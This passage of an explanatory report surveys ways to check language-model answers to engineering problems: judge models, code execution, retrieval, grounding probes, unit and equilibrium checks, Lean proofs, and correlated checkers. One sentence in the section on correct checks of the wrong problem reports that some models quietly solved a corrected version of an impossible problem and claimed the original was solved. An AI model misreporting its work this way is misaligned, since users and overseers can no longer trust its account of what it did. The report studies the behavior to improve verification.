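| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Arithmetic errors caught | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
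| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

The automatic checks caught none of the 60 misstated rules, because every number was right. The judges caught about a third at best, and their lack of false alarms overstates their accuracy. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro judged the models' own solutions, it flagged 15 steps that had passed the arithmetic check and led to correct answers, but experts found errors in only seven.

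### Letting the model run code

Running code prevents arithmetic errors only if the model uses it and sets up the right calculation. ChatGPT-4o benefited when researchers told it to calculate forces in Python. Gull and colleagues gave two later models an optional Python interpreter for 450 problems. Claude Sonnet 5 ran code on two-thirds of the problems, and its score rose from 98.2% to 99.2%. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 86.2% to 85.9%. Neither change was statistically significant.

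GPT-5.4 mini gained far more from extra reasoning, which raised its score to 96.4% on the same problems. Claude Sonnet 5 had little room to improve, and the experiment does not show what requiring models to use code would achieve. A model can also fail to use a correct calculation. In the tests with impossible engineering problems, Claude Opus 5 often accepted a load that its own code had shown to be too high.

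### Looking up sources

Retrieval gives a model documents to work from, such as a textbook chapter or a design code. Gull and colleagues tested a simple form of retrieval by supplying the governing equations for 405 problems. The weakest of three models, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 81.0% to 87.8%, partly because it left fewer answers blank. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 changed by less than two percentage points, so difficulty recalling equations probably did not limit their scores.

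In practice, the model has to find the right passage first. Sánchez gave six models 41 questions about financial documents, once with only the relevant files and once with those files among many others. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% with only the relevant files and from 68% to 81% with the others included. The test does not show whether the models missed the passage or misread it, and some of its conclusions depend on how the automatic grader treated borderline answers. An engineer searching a folder with several editions of a design code could face a similar problem.

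A model may also cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests for this with a second, open model that reads the source and the answer. A probe on that model's activations separated supported answers from unsupported ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. The method works even on answers from a closed chatbot, but the user has to run the second model.

The method was less useful where errors were rare. About 35% of all test answers contained an unsupported claim, but the rate was near 10% for two of the models that wrote them. For those two models, the probe's F1 score was about 0.40. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. If both shares were equal, the probe would have missed about 60% of the errors, and about 60% of its flags would have been false alarms.

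### Units, equilibrium and orders of magnitude

Engineers have long used quick checks that need no software. Take the 4 m beam from the earlier example, with a simple support at each end and a load P of 10 kN at mid-span. Its greatest deflection is

δ = PL³/(48EI)

where L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material and I describes the shape of the cross-section. With E = 200 GPa and I = 1,000 cm⁴, EI is 2 × 10⁶ N·m², and the beam sags by 6.7 mm.

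Suppose a model writes PL²/(48EI) instead. The numerator has units of N·m², and so does EI, so the result is a pure number. A deflection has to be a length, so checking the units exposes the mistake.

Now suppose the model writes PL³/(192EI), the formula for a beam clamped at both ends. N·m³ divided by N·m² gives metres, so this formula passes the unit check. With a span of 4 m, both wrong formulas give the same figure, 0.0017. If the model attached "m" to the first result without working out the units, it would report 1.7 mm in both cases, a quarter of the true deflection.

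*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026), a paper on physics education, states that matching units are necessary but not sufficient for an equation to be correct, since a units check does not detect errors in numerical factors such as 4π. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) describes a program that automates the check and reports a severe modelling error when two terms in a sum have different units.

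Other checks catch different mistakes:

- **Equilibrium** exposes the wrong bending moment from PL/8. A value of 5 kN·m instead of 10 would need a moment at the supports, which simple supports cannot provide.
- **Limiting cases** test a formula where the answer is obvious. For a load at distances a and b from the supports, the moment under the load is Pab/L. This becomes zero when the load reaches a support, and PL/4 when it is at mid-span. The clamped-beam deflection formula passes some simple tests of this kind, because it also gives zero for no load or no span.
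- **Orders of magnitude** expose an error of a factor of a thousand, such as the one in GPT-4's circuit design at Georgia Tech. Deflections of 1.7 mm and 6.7 mm are both believable for a 4 m beam.

Unit errors seem to be rare in the answers of recent models. For *EngTrace*, three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and classified the error. They attributed it to calculation in 261 of the 411 readings, to a wrong formula or principle in 73, and to units in only one. A units check might catch more errors than that, because the experts recorded only the most fundamental error in each answer, and some wrong formulas also give wrong units. But it would miss most arithmetic errors, because they usually leave the units unchanged.

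### A correct check of the wrong problem

Given simple supports, an independent numerical solver would return 6.7 mm and expose the wrong factor in the deflection formula. But if the student describes the ends as clamped, the solver returns 1.7 mm, which is correct for clamped ends but appears to confirm the model's mistake. As with benchmark answer keys, a second solver does not help if it receives the same wrong description.

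The geometry experiment by Khaitan and colleagues had the same problem. They used Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof. Two proofs passed the check but did not solve the intended problems, because the questions as written left out conditions. In one, the wording allowed a quantity a to be zero, so the equation imposed no real restriction. The researchers did not count either proof as a success.

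They also had one language model translate each formal statement back into ordinary mathematical English and another compare it with the original. This exposed two faulty statements in earlier drafts. Similarly, students can list the supports, loads and dimensions that the solver used and compare them with the question.

An outside check is more likely to miss an error when the model changes the problem itself. Yang and Wang found that some models answered a corrected version of an impossible problem and reported the original as solved. A solver given the corrected version would confirm the numbers, so a better test for this kind of error is to ask separately whether the original design is feasible.

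### Checkers that share the mistake

A second language model is a convenient checker, but it may make the same mistake as the first. In Ding's experiment, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the questions both got wrong, each model also usually repeated its own answer across runs, with average agreement of about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for the Claude models.

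Giving the checker verified information reduces this risk. In *EngTrace*, the judge received the correct value of each intermediate quantity, so it only had to decide whether the solution reached that value, not solve the problem itself. Experts confirmed 83 of the 98 rulings that a solution had reached the correct value. However, someone had to prepare these values in advance, which a student with a new question cannot do.

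### Checks in teaching

Course designers can prepare such material, but the trials described earlier do not isolate its effect. Students who used GPT Tutor, which worked from verified solutions, did not have the lower exam results seen with the unguarded version, but GPT Tutor also withheld direct answers. In the German Physics Olympiad study, GPT-4o's feedback still contained errors even though the model had a list of what a good solution should contain. One of the Wollongong tutors had a mathematics engine, but such an engine can do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong efficiency for a turbine if the formula is wrong.

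Students also check answers themselves. Some of the Boston University students solved the problem again, which can catch a wrong numerical factor that a units check would miss, but the survey there did not measure how many errors they found.
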